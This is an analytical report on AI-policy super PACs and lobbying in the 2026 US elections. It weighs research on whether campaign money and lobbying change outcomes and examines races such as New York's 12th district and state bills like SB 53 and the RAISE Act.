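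On this view, a good AI law that passed because rich people funded the campaign for it would still set a bad precedent. Today's donors may want what most voters want, but later donors may not, and voters can't remove any of them. Many of the new donors also own shares in companies that the law would regulate. They may sincerely want strict rules and still favour ones that burden those companies' competitors more.

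The Campaign Legal Center incorrectly names OpenAI among the donors. OpenAI says in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it has neither started nor funded a political action committee. Its president and his wife gave as individuals, though that distinction matters little to critics of concentrated wealth.

Pro-safety donors answer that they are protecting politicians' freedom to speak. In *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, says he started giving after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising. He didn't want a repeat of 2024, when, in his view, the cryptocurrency industry's money shaped most candidates' positions. Leicht, who also defends the spending, would have preferred to reform campaign finance, but he expects the money to arrive anyway and wants it to do as little damage as possible.

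Eliosoff's argument was stronger early in 2026 than at the end of the year. By 6 November, super PACs that favoured AI regulation had spent $44.4 million on independent expenditures, against $27.9 million by those aligned with the industry, according to figures Gage took from Transformer's tracker. Pro-safety donors can no longer say they are only catching up, though they can still say they face a rich opponent, since Leading the Future had raised more than $140 million and kept over $20 million for later.

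Donors could meet one part of the objection by giving openly, which requires no change in the law. Transformer found it ironic that Public First Action, which campaigns for transparency from AI companies, hides most of its donors, while Leading the Future's super PAC names all of its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave the Public First network $500,000 under his own name, told Transformer that its use of a 501(c)(4) "seems pretty standard." The hidden share then grew. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to the network's Democratic super PAC in the second quarter. Congress could require disclosure under existing Supreme Court precedent. The Brennan Center points out that the justices voted 8–1 in *Citizens United* that the government may make political spenders name their donors.

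Guardrails Alliance says its goal is to "make AI money politically toxic." It launched in June with about $5 million from tech workers and unions (Constantin 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*) and had raised $11.7 million by October. Its first general-election advertisements cost $1.2 million and attacked two Republicans and a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported (Curi 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Shaunna Thomas, the alliance's executive director, told Curi that the elections would test whether candidates who took industry money and opposed regulation would lose, and whether people would see that as a central reason for their defeat.

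All five of the group's general-election targets lost. But four were Republicans in a strong year for Democrats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the swing to Democrats. Organisers at Make the Road Action are more confident, in *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms* (In These Times), that rejecting Big Tech money helped candidates win. Whether or not the organisers are right, other politicians may believe them and refuse the money.

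Most of these campaigners object to particular donors rather than to large gifts in general. More than 50 groups back a pledge in QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* to refuse money only from Leading the Future. The advocacy group Demand Progress also targets only Leading the Future. It leaves alone a super PAC associated with Anthropic because that company seems "at least somewhat less evil", in the words of The American Prospect (2026). Guardrails Alliance accepts money from people who work in AI. This distinction may not last, because once voters distrust AI money, a candidate with $2 million of support from Anthropic's employees will have trouble explaining why that money is different.

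### The questions of fact

Someone who thinks it wrong in principle for a few rich people to spend without limit on elections won't change their mind because the spending works. Most of the other disagreements turn on evidence:

- **Elections:** Does campaign spending change who wins? The case for super PACs needs it to, and Leicht thinks it rarely does in races where both sides spend heavily.
- **Policy:** Can lobbying and advertising change what politicians support, and how much does that cost?
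- **Saturation:** How much money can AI politics use well, and would a larger number of groups raise that amount?
- **Opposition:** Do opponents spend more when AI safety donors do, and does it matter whether the money comes from one network or twenty?
- **Party:** Does money that mostly helps Democrats turn AI safety into a Democratic cause, and does that cost it more votes in Congress than it gains?
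- **Credibility:** Do officials and companies trust researchers less when their funders spend on elections through separate organisations, and how long does the damage last?
- **Public opinion:** Does this spending pull AI policy away from what voters want, or towards it?

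## Whether campaign spending changes who wins elections

Winning candidates have usually spent more than losing ones. That doesn't prove that money wins elections, because donors like to back candidates who are likely to win anyway. Political scientists mainly get around this problem by choosing at random which voters hear from a campaign, or by comparing neighbouring places that happen to get different amounts of advertising.

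### What the research found

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled the results of 40 earlier randomized experiments and reported nine new ones. In a typical experiment, a campaign contacts a randomly chosen half of the voters on a list, and researchers later ask both halves whom they support. In general elections, the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero in both sets of experiments. Most of the experiments tested letters, phone calls or home visits, and very few tested television.

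Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact changed voters' minds in only two situations. Contact long before election day persuaded some voters, but the effect faded. Contact also worked when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign put a lot of effort into finding persuadable voters. Working America, a group linked to the labour movement, ran early experiments to find such voters. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls and intuition.

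Television advertising is harder to randomise, so researchers compare similar voters on either side of a media market's border. US stations broadcast to fixed markets, so these voters can see very different numbers of political advertisements. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) used these borders, along with changes over time, to study elections from 2000 to 2018 for offices from president to state treasurer. Advertising moved votes at every level, but much more for lower offices than for president. Vavreck told The New Republic that the effects "are small and go away quickly", though they can still matter in a close race.

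Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, applied the border method to presidential elections. Total advertising barely affected turnout. But when one party's advertising advantage grew by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, its vote lead grew by about half a percentage point. They think advertising mainly changed which party's supporters voted, while Sides and colleagues think it mainly changed people's minds.

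These findings conflict less than they seem to. Most field experiments are too small to detect a shift of half a percentage point, but a shift that size can decide a very close election.

Newer studies also find small effects. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal et al., 2023) tested an $8.9 million programme of digital advertisements against Donald Trump in 2020 and found no detectable effect on average turnout. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt et al., 2024) analysed 617 advertisements that campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. Some advertisements persuaded more people than others, but common theories of persuasion predicted poorly which ones would. A super PAC that tests its advertisements before buying airtime may therefore persuade more voters for the same money.

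Primary voters are easier to persuade than general election voters. Most people vote for their party in a general election, whatever a super PAC tells them, but primary candidates usually share a party and many voters know little about any of them. Kalla and Broockman describe voters in primaries and ballot measures as more persuadable, according to HuffPost's *Traditional Campaign Tactics Are Basically A Waste Of Time, New Study Concludes*. Fewer people also vote in primaries, so each vote gained counts for more.

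### What $1 million could buy

*Votes or Money?* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2011) estimated that an additional vote in a US House election costs a politician $100 to $400, depending on the district. The example below uses $400 because prices have risen since then, and it assumes that each vote adds one to the candidate's lead.

| | Primary with 50,000 voters | General election with 300,000 voters |
|---|---|---|
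| Votes gained for $1 million | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Gain in the candidate's lead | 5 points | 0.8 points |
| Assumed standard error of a forecast of the lead | 15 points | 7 points |
| Chance of changing the winner if the race looks even | 13% | 5% |
| Chance of changing the winner if the candidate looks 20 points behind | 7% | 0.1% |

The forecast errors are rough assumptions, but primaries are harder to predict than general elections. Money is therefore less likely to decide a primary that looks even, because the final margin is often too large for a five-point shift to change the winner. Because of the same uncertainty, a primary candidate who looks far behind still has a chance.

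Under the same assumptions, $1 million in a primary with 100,000 voters would change the winner about 7% of the time. Stein-Perlman's calculation for Alex Bores used six percentage points, so his figure was reasonable for early money.

The general-election figure may be too high. If Kalla and Broockman are right about persuasion, much of the $1 million would achieve nothing. In 2024 about five of the 435 House races were decided by fewer than 2,500 votes, and donors could not have known in advance which five. The $400 rate also cannot hold indefinitely, because campaigns win over the easiest voters first and later advertisements reach many of the same people.

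### Candidates who would have won anyway

Leading the Future did well in the March primaries partly because it backed candidates who were already likely to win. Its Republican super PAC spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann in Texas. Trump had endorsed both, and both avoided a run-off by winning more than half the vote. Transformer noted that neither race was ever close. Its Democratic super PAC, Think Big, later spent $503,893 on Joseph Morelle, a New York congressman who won his primary, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*.

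Public First took more risks in March. All three of its Texas candidates went to run-offs, and Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina won narrowly after its Democratic super PAC spent $1.62 million on her. Of all these races, the spending is most likely to have changed the result in Foushee's, though a narrow win alone doesn't show that it did.

In *Election results*, Molly White, a writer who tracks political spending by technology companies, compared primary spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs with the outcomes in 88 congressional seats. The groups got the outcome they wanted in 80, but White calculated that 28% of their $133.8 million went to the losing side.

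A super PAC may spend most on a candidate who is already in trouble, so a defeat doesn't prove that its money was useless. In New York City's 2025 primary, super PACs spent $30 million on losing campaigns and failed in eight major contests, according to Citizens Union's *How Big Money Lost and Small Donors Won* (2025), but their candidates might have lost by more without that money.

### The race for New York's 12th district

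AI groups spent far more on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, than on any other House primary. Democrats voted on 23 June 2026 to choose a successor to Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. Micah Lasher, a state legislator, won with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, came third with 11%.

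Published estimates of the money spent for Bores range from about $15 million to $19 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two main networks spent $21.3 million for and against him. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts Leading the Future's share at $8.1 million. Subtracting that from Sledge's total leaves about $13 million for Public First, but Stan puts Public First's spending at $15 million. City & State gives $18 million for all the groups that supported Bores.

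The difference of about $5 million fits what is known about two smaller super PACs, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC. You Can Push Back is funded by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic. He pledged $3.5 million for the race, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Dream NYC's donors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street.

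Lasher also had rich supporters. The super PAC Stand for New York had spent $8.7 million supporting him by mid-June, while Nuestro PAC had spent $2 million opposing him, according to the campaign finance page *Micah Charles Lasher*. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to support Lasher. The table leaves out Bloomberg's contribution because some of it may be the same money that Stand for New York spent.

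| Outside spending | Helped Bores | Helped Lasher |
|---|---|---|
| Public First network, for Bores | About $13 million | |
| Other pro-safety groups, for Bores | About $5 million | |
| Nuestro PAC, against Lasher | $2 million | |
| Leading the Future, against Bores | | $8.1 million |
| Stand for New York, for Lasher | | $8.7 million |
| **Total** | **About $20 million** | **About $17 million** |

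Bores and his opponents had nearly equal outside help when all groups are counted, though he had more than twice as much as they did from the AI groups alone.

Lasher also had the stronger endorsements. Governor Kathy Hochul and Nadler, his former boss, both supported him. Bores had support from unions, according to West Side Spirit's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I. is “the Fight of Our Time”* (2026), and from Carolyn Maloney, who used to represent part of the district, according to Fortune (2026). Lasher campaigned on housing, affordability and his long record in Democratic politics, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Rogelberg writes that Lasher was expected to win.

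Leading the Future attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with contracts for immigration enforcement. He replied that he had quit over those contracts. In March, Politico reported that he had owned Palantir shares until January, three months into his campaign. The attack could hurt him among Democrats who did not object to regulating AI.

Some of Bores's allies think the attacks on him helped his campaign. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI safeguards, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). The attacks brought Bores national attention, but also millions of dollars from Leading the Future's opponents, so it is hard to tell which helped him.

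A March poll by Public First Action had Bores at 20%, one point ahead of Lasher, when pro-safety groups had spent only $602,208 on him, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. Leading the Future's poll showed a very different result. If Public First Action's poll was right, Bores went from one point ahead to four points behind while his supporters spent another $17 million. But Lasher's supporters were also spending heavily, and Bores might have done worse without that money.

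The cost per vote must have been well above the $400 in the earlier example. A lead of four points and a few thousand votes implies that roughly 100,000 people voted, about 35,000 of them for Bores. Even if $18 million of advertising had won him every one of those votes, each would have cost more than $500.

Bores's defeat also did not deprive AI safety of a vote in Congress. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. After winning, he promised to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores and said he "won't be taking my cues" from either AI company. Donors were therefore paying for the difference between a leading advocate and a sympathetic colleague. That difference may be large, because most bills need someone who understands the subject and will spend years on it. But it is smaller than the difference between a supporter and an opponent, and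 any estimate of what the $18 million could have achieved has to be based on the smaller difference.

Both networks may have wanted something besides the seat. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians, a view Leicht shares.

### Why the published totals differ

Totals for the 2026 elections range from $72.3 million to $250 million, mainly because they cover different groups. The lowest combines the two sides' totals that Gage took from Transformer's tracker, which counts only AI super PACs' independent expenditures in FEC records. White's tracker shows $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan.

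Reporting delays may explain part of that $6.7 million gap. In the South Carolina Senate race alone, the FEC records Gage used showed $3.2 million from Leading the Future's network, while press reports put the total at $4.8 million.

The $250 million figure comes from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, and includes spending by the cryptocurrency industry. If AI groups spent $79 million of it, cryptocurrency groups spent about $170 million. White found that the side these super PACs backed lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning, and that $74.7 million went to the losing side. But cryptocurrency groups spent more than $64 million on one of those races, the Ohio Senate contest. Her count also combines Public First with Leading the Future, which have opposing goals, so it can't show how either group did.

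Federal totals leave out money for state races. Meta put $45 million into one super PAC to fight state AI bills and was putting $65 million into two others, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Some trackers, including *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, count this state money. Press reports sometimes give how much a group has raised, and Leading the Future raised far more than it spent.

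### The November results

Former Democratic congressman Brad Carson runs Public First's Democratic super PAC, Jobs and Democracy, and former Republican congressman Chris Stewart runs its Republican one, Defending Our Values. By July, three-quarters of the network's spending had supported Democrats, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*, and most of that went to Bores. Defending Our Values had less than $315,000 left at the end of June, Axios reported. In July, Public First Action announced $15 million to help a dozen Republican members of Congress, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

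Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together focused on defeating candidates. Two Democratic operatives founded Guardrails Alliance. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. The table shows the results Gage compiled.

| Network | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, candidates supported | Won: Manny Rutinel (Colorado 8), Brian Poindexter (Ohio 7), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania 7), Scott Wiener (California 11) | Won: Pete Ricketts (Nebraska Senate). Lost: Carlos De La Cruz (Texas 35), Rhett Marques (Alabama 2), Scott Singer (Florida 25), Alex Mealer (Texas 9) |
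| Leading the Future, candidates supported | Won: Jared Moskowitz (Florida 25) and others in safe seats | Won: safe seats. Lost: Darline Graham (South Carolina Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana 1), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina 1) |
| Guardrails Alliance, candidates opposed | Lost: Jimmy Gomez (California 34) | Lost: Jon Husted (Ohio Senate), Flint, Jay Feely (Arizona 1), Buckhout |
| Tomorrow Together, candidates opposed | None | Lost: Husted, Roger Marshall (Kansas Senate), Juan Ciscomani (Arizona 6), Tom Barrett (Michigan 7), Derrick Van Orden (Wisconsin 3), Rob Bresnahan (Pennsylvania 8) |

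Much of this money had little chance of changing a result in November. A few days before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and lost all three of the races that Gage counts as competitive.

Public First's results in competitive seats are too few to support much of a conclusion. White's list of 16 competitive races with AI or cryptocurrency money includes three candidates Public First backed. Rutinel and Ricketts won, and Marques lost. But the $263,000 for Ricketts and $960,000 for Marques went to their primaries, so their November results don't show whether Public First's advertisements work in a general election. Wiener won in San Francisco, where a Democrat was bound to win.

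Colorado's 8th district was a more promising place to spend. Rutinel, a state legislator, had to win a contested primary before facing the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans. Larsen's super PAC spent $977,000 supporting him in the primary. One advertisement promoted a law he had sponsored and quoted Pope Leo XIV on the dangers of algorithms, according to The Downballot's *Why the first American pope just showed up in a campaign ad*. Public First then spent $600,000 against Evans, who had won the seat by fewer than 2,500 votes in 2024. That $600,000 could have changed the result in a year as close as 2024, but Rutinel might well have won in 2026 without it.

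### Separating the money from the Democratic wave

Democrats gained so much ground in 2026 that advertising can explain very little of it. Johnny Garcia beat De La Cruz in Texas's 35th district and improved on the 2024 result there by 21.3 points. Adam Hamilton beat Marshall in Kansas and improved on the 2024 result there by 21.0 points. Both figures come from *Election Night 2026* (2026), a memo by The Bench, which supported both Democrats and wants credit for their performance. Even so, the swings are many times larger than any advertising effect Spenkuch and Toniatti found.

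Gage's count of "11 for 11" for Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together is less impressive for the same reason. Both groups opposed Husted, so the 11 defeats involve ten people. Nine of them were Republicans, who could all have lost because of a single national swing against their party.

The wave also meant that donors who picked the closest races in the October polls often funded races that turned out not to be close. Yglesias (2026) writes in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* that the result was over four points more Democratic than public information suggested. Spreading money across more races might have helped, but better advertisements would not have solved the problem.

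Husted lost the Ohio Senate race to Sherrod Brown despite the cryptocurrency groups' $64 million, so even a huge sum cannot guarantee victory. His loss doesn't show that Guardrails Alliance or Tomorrow Together defeated him. To test that, researchers would have to compare the candidates these groups attacked with similar Republicans they left alone, and see which lost more support.

Guardrails Alliance attacked Gomez, a Democratic incumbent in Los Angeles, for being supported by Leading the Future. He lost in a year when Democrats did well almost everywhere, so he is the only target whose defeat is hard to attribute to the Democratic wave. His loss is the best evidence in Guardrails Alliance's record that such attacks can work, but it is a single race.

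## Lobbying in Washington and in the state capitals

Donors who doubt they can change who wins elections can instead pay to lobby the people already in office. Some companies have earned enormous returns from lobbying, but their campaigns had little in common with an attempt to pass AI safety rules.

### What the money buys

Most lobbyists spend their time helping politicians who already agree with them. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) draws on more than 300 interviews about policy fights in Washington and describes lobbyists and their allies in government as members of a team. A member of Congress can introduce a bill and press colleagues to support it, but has a small staff and many other subjects to follow. An outside group can assign several people to one bill to do the research, draft text and recruit other organisations.

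In one campaign, lobbyists sorted the House into 223 firm opponents, 131 firm supporters and 81 members with mixed views. They gave the count to allied party leaders, found out what the undecided members wanted, and asked supporters to talk to those members. This kind of help is probably more valuable on AI than on most subjects, because few congressional offices employ anyone who could write an audit requirement for an AI model.

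Political donors also find it easier to meet senior people. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes a 2013 experiment in which CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 House offices to meet some of its members about a bill to ban a chemical. All of these members had given to political campaigns. The group told a randomly chosen third of the offices that the visitors were donors and told the rest that they were constituents.

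Eight of the 64 offices that knew they were dealing with donors (12.5%) offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with three of the 127 other offices (2.4%). These counts are small. Roughly half the offices in each group offered some kind of meeting, so donors mainly gained access to more senior people.

The experiment provides little evidence on whether access changes policy. Only nine members co-sponsored the bill during the study, at equal rates in the two groups, and Congress never voted on it. It is also unclear whether the Center for AI Policy's many meetings with congressional staff changed policy.

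### How much lobbying changes policy

In 2004 Congress temporarily let US companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of at most 5.25%, instead of the usual 35%. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) compared what companies had spent lobbying for this tax holiday with the tax they saved, and found that they saved more than $220 for every $1 spent. The drug company Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and saved more than $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009).

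The calculation attributes the entire saving to lobbying, as if Congress would otherwise have done nothing. Companies that hadn't lobbied could also use the tax holiday, so no single company's spending secured its own tax cut. Researchers who later studied the same law tried to separate the effect of lobbying from other differences between companies. They estimated that each additional dollar spent on lobbying produced about $32 in tax savings. Both figures come from a campaign that succeeded. Mazza told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody knows whether such returns are normal.

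*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) covers 538 energy policies that Congress considered in 2007 and 2008, including those that failed. Only 45 became law. The study tracks individual policies rather than bills because Congress often moves a provision from one bill to another. For example, a tax credit for solar power failed as part of an energy bill and then passed as part of the bank bailout.

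Energy companies and their trade associations spent about $608 million on lobbying in those two years. Kang estimates that this spending changed a policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points on average. A group would have to spend at least $3 million to change that chance by 1.2 points, even if nobody else lobbied. Lobbying by rivals cancelled out about a fifth of the direct effects.

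Lobbying was still profitable, with average returns of 137% to 152%, because the average policy was worth more than $500 million to the group that lobbied on it. Increasing the chance of gaining $500 million by 1.2 percentage points is worth $6 million, twice the $3 million it costs.

Frank Baumgartner, Leech and three other political scientists followed 98 randomly chosen issues across industries for four years. Their book, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), reports that resources were only weakly related to outcomes. In an earlier paper from the same project, Leech and colleagues found that the richer side won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on how they measured resources.

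One reason is that the two sides were usually well matched. One side was much richer on only 19 of the 98 issues. In seven of those cases the richer side was defending existing policy, and it won six. In the other 12 it wanted change and won five, little better than the rate of change across all the issues. The samples are small, but money seems to be better at blocking a change than at securing one.

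The position of the president's administration mattered more than money. With other factors held constant, supporters of a change had a 24% chance of getting it within two years if the administration didn't oppose them, and a 6% chance if it did. Supporters who were well ahead of their opponents in resources had a 32% chance, compared with 17% for those who were well behind.

Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts the book with a study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who examined more than 2,000 policy questions and found that the positions of the leading interest groups and industries predicted the outcome much better than public opinion did. Both findings could be right if rich groups exert much of their influence earlier, by keeping subjects off the agenda. Baumgartner and his colleagues would have missed this because they studied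 issues that lobbyists were already working on. Kang, in *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment*, also warns that political activity may stop some policies from reaching Congress.

### Why high returns on narrow favours don't carry over

Eli Lilly could judge its lobbying by comparing the costs with its tax bill. The benefit of a good AI safety law goes to everyone and nobody can measure it directly, so donors have to estimate how much the law would reduce the risk.

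If each additional $3 million kept raising the chance of enactment by 1.2 percentage points, as in Kang's estimate, donors would pay $250 million for each law they could expect to gain. This is only an illustration, because returns would probably fall long before that and AI policy may differ from energy policy. A law that prevented a catastrophe would be well worth $250 million, but one that only required reports might achieve nothing, and donors can't learn from the lobbying studies which kind they would get.

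A broad rule also faces more determined opponents. The cost of the tax holiday was spread across taxpayers, few of whom had a reason to hire a lobbyist, while an audit requirement for advanced AI models imposes its costs on a few very rich companies. The American Clean Energy and Security Act, a climate bill that passed the House in 2009 and died in the Senate, is a closer comparison. According to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*, companies that expected to lose money from the bill lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain.

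Narrow favours are easier to slip into a larger bill than a licensing system for AI models, which is too large and controversial to pass unnoticed. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) accuses Meta of trying to add a clause to a child safety bill that would have protected the industry from lawsuits about children's safety and privacy.

Even a proposal with money, public support and no organised opposition can fail. In 2000 nearly 100 groups backed the repeal of a 3% tax on phone bills, which dated from the Spanish-American War. The House passed the bill with two votes against, but the Senate had other priorities and ran out of time, according to Leech and colleagues. By the next session the budget surplus had disappeared, and repeal no longer had a chance. Donors who want a new federal law on AI will probably have to pay for several years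 of work and may still get nothing.

### What AI companies and safety groups spend

Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any big technology company (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that AI companies' lobbying jumped that quarter, when both parties were criticising the industry.

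The table compares Issue One's figures for the second quarter of 2026 with figures for the third quarter of 2025 from Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*.

| Company | July–September 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8 million | Nearly $6 million |
| Anthropic | $1.01 million | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.9 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $0.92 million | $1.2 million |

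Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $5.3 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and Microsoft spent about $3 million. These two companies and the four in the table paid for 324 lobbyists, or about one for every 1.5 members of Congress. Issue One puts total spending by 11 technology companies and their trade associations at $41.8 million for the first half of the year, 10% more than a year earlier.

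These totals overstate lobbying on AI because the larger companies also lobby on antitrust, privacy and children's use of social media. Outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. This measure is narrower, though it includes work for clients outside the technology industry.

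Pro-safety groups spend far less. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, less than Meta spends in five days. In early 2024 the fund and the Center for AI Policy had ten registered lobbyists between them. Other pro-safety groups lobby too, and the field has raised much more money since then, so the gap in 2026 may be smaller. Anthropic's lobbying is hard to assign to a side because the company supports some safety rules but also has commercial interests to protect.

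Donors don't have to match the industry's spending. If Baumgartner and his colleagues are right, a safety group gains more from a committee chair or senior official who wants the same law than from a larger budget. When Leech and colleagues compared the two sides' resources on each issue, only support from mid-level officials was clearly linked to success.

Nvidia spent $4.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025, seven times as much as in 2024, and the White House reversed a ban on selling advanced chips to China. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* presents the reversal as one of several rewards for big spenders. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also had direct access to President Trump, which few safety groups could get however much they spent.

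### State legislatures compared with Congress

A lobbying budget goes further in a state capital because there are fewer legislators to persuade. The table uses a budget of $5 million as an example.

| | State legislature | Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 120 in California, 213 in New York | 535 |
| Money per member | About $42,000 in California, $23,000 in New York | About $9,000 |
| What a bill needs | Majorities in both houses and the governor's signature | A House majority, usually 60 Senate votes, and the president's signature |
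| Speed | California enacted a frontier AI law a year after its governor vetoed an earlier bill | No comprehensive frontier AI law by October 2026 |
| Reach | Companies that do business in the state | The whole country, including chip exports and national security |
| Risk of preemption | High | None |

The money per member is only a rough guide, since most legislators follow their party or the committee that handled the bill. The California and New York legislatures passed all the main AI safety bills described below. The obstacle was the governors, so a group that spent its whole budget on legislators would have lobbied the wrong people.

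State laws also have effects beyond state borders. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and none can easily ignore California or New York. If California requires a company to publish a safety plan, people everywhere can read it. But states can't control chip exports or negotiate with China, and Congress can override their laws.

### Three bills in California and New York

SB 1047, a California bill introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener in 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. It would also have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after intense lobbying by technology companies and investors.

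Money helped the opponents organise, but Newsom had other reasons to veto the bill. Prominent California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it. Newsom objected that it regulated models by their size, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. No one can say whether he would have signed it if the companies had not opposed it.

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It left out the parts of SB 1047 that companies had most disliked, and Anthropic endorsed it. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had commissioned a report from AI experts, which gave him a basis for signing a narrower bill. The industry had at least as much money in 2025 as in 2024, so a change in spending can't explain why he vetoed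 the first bill and signed the second.

New York's RAISE Act met "fierce opposition from the tech industry", according to Transformer. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The lobbying probably helped weaken the bill but didn't stop it. Hochul also had a reason apart from the lobbying to follow California, because similar rules in two large states are easier for companies to obey and for a governor to defend.

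By June 2026 Illinois had gone further with SB 315, under which outside auditors check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. Because each state could build on what another had done, donors who fund a campaign in one state may also make the next one cheaper, but no study has measured by how much.

### The defeat of the 2025 moratorium

Industry's main response to state laws is to seek federal preemption. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a large budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, which had looked likely to pass a day earlier.

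Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes the final days. Republican governors and state senators spoke out against the moratorium. On the Sunday before the vote, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee made a deal with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas to shorten it to five years and exempt laws on child safety and the use of artists' likenesses. That night LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis showing that the exemptions might not work. Advocacy groups took it to Senate leaders on Monday, while Steve Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis reportedly pressed Blackburn to change her mind. She abandoned the deal late that night, and Cruz gave up.

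Donors' money mattered in this fight because it had already paid for people who could respond at once. LawAI needed lawyers who could analyse a new text within hours, and Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation needed a coalition ready to use that analysis. All of this cost far less than the industry's lobbying budget. The safety groups were also defending existing state powers, and the research suggests that advocates have the best chance when they defend what already exists.

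The safety groups couldn't have defeated the moratorium alone. Blackburn had been willing to accept it as long as it spared the laws she cared about, and many of its other opponents were mainly worried about children. Transformer credits the safety groups with helping to change her mind, but thinks a moratorium that blocked only rules on extreme risks, like those in SB 1047, would probably have passed.

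### The Trahan-Obernolte bill

In June 2026 two members of the House, Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, published a draft that offered safety groups much of what they wanted in exchange for preemption. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called the 269-page Great American AI Act the most serious AI safety bill so far. It would have:

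- given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, legal authority and $100 million a year;
- required developers to publish safety information, much as SB 53 and the RAISE Act do;
- required regular audits by licensed outside organisations, which would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate as well as whether it followed them;
- overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them.

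The draft didn't require companies to follow the auditors' recommendations, but an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would. The sponsors described the preemption clause as narrow, but critics thought it could also remove some child safety laws without replacing them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI opposed the draft bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation also ran advertisements against Trahan that linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht, who liked the draft, says none of the advertisements discussed its safety provisions.

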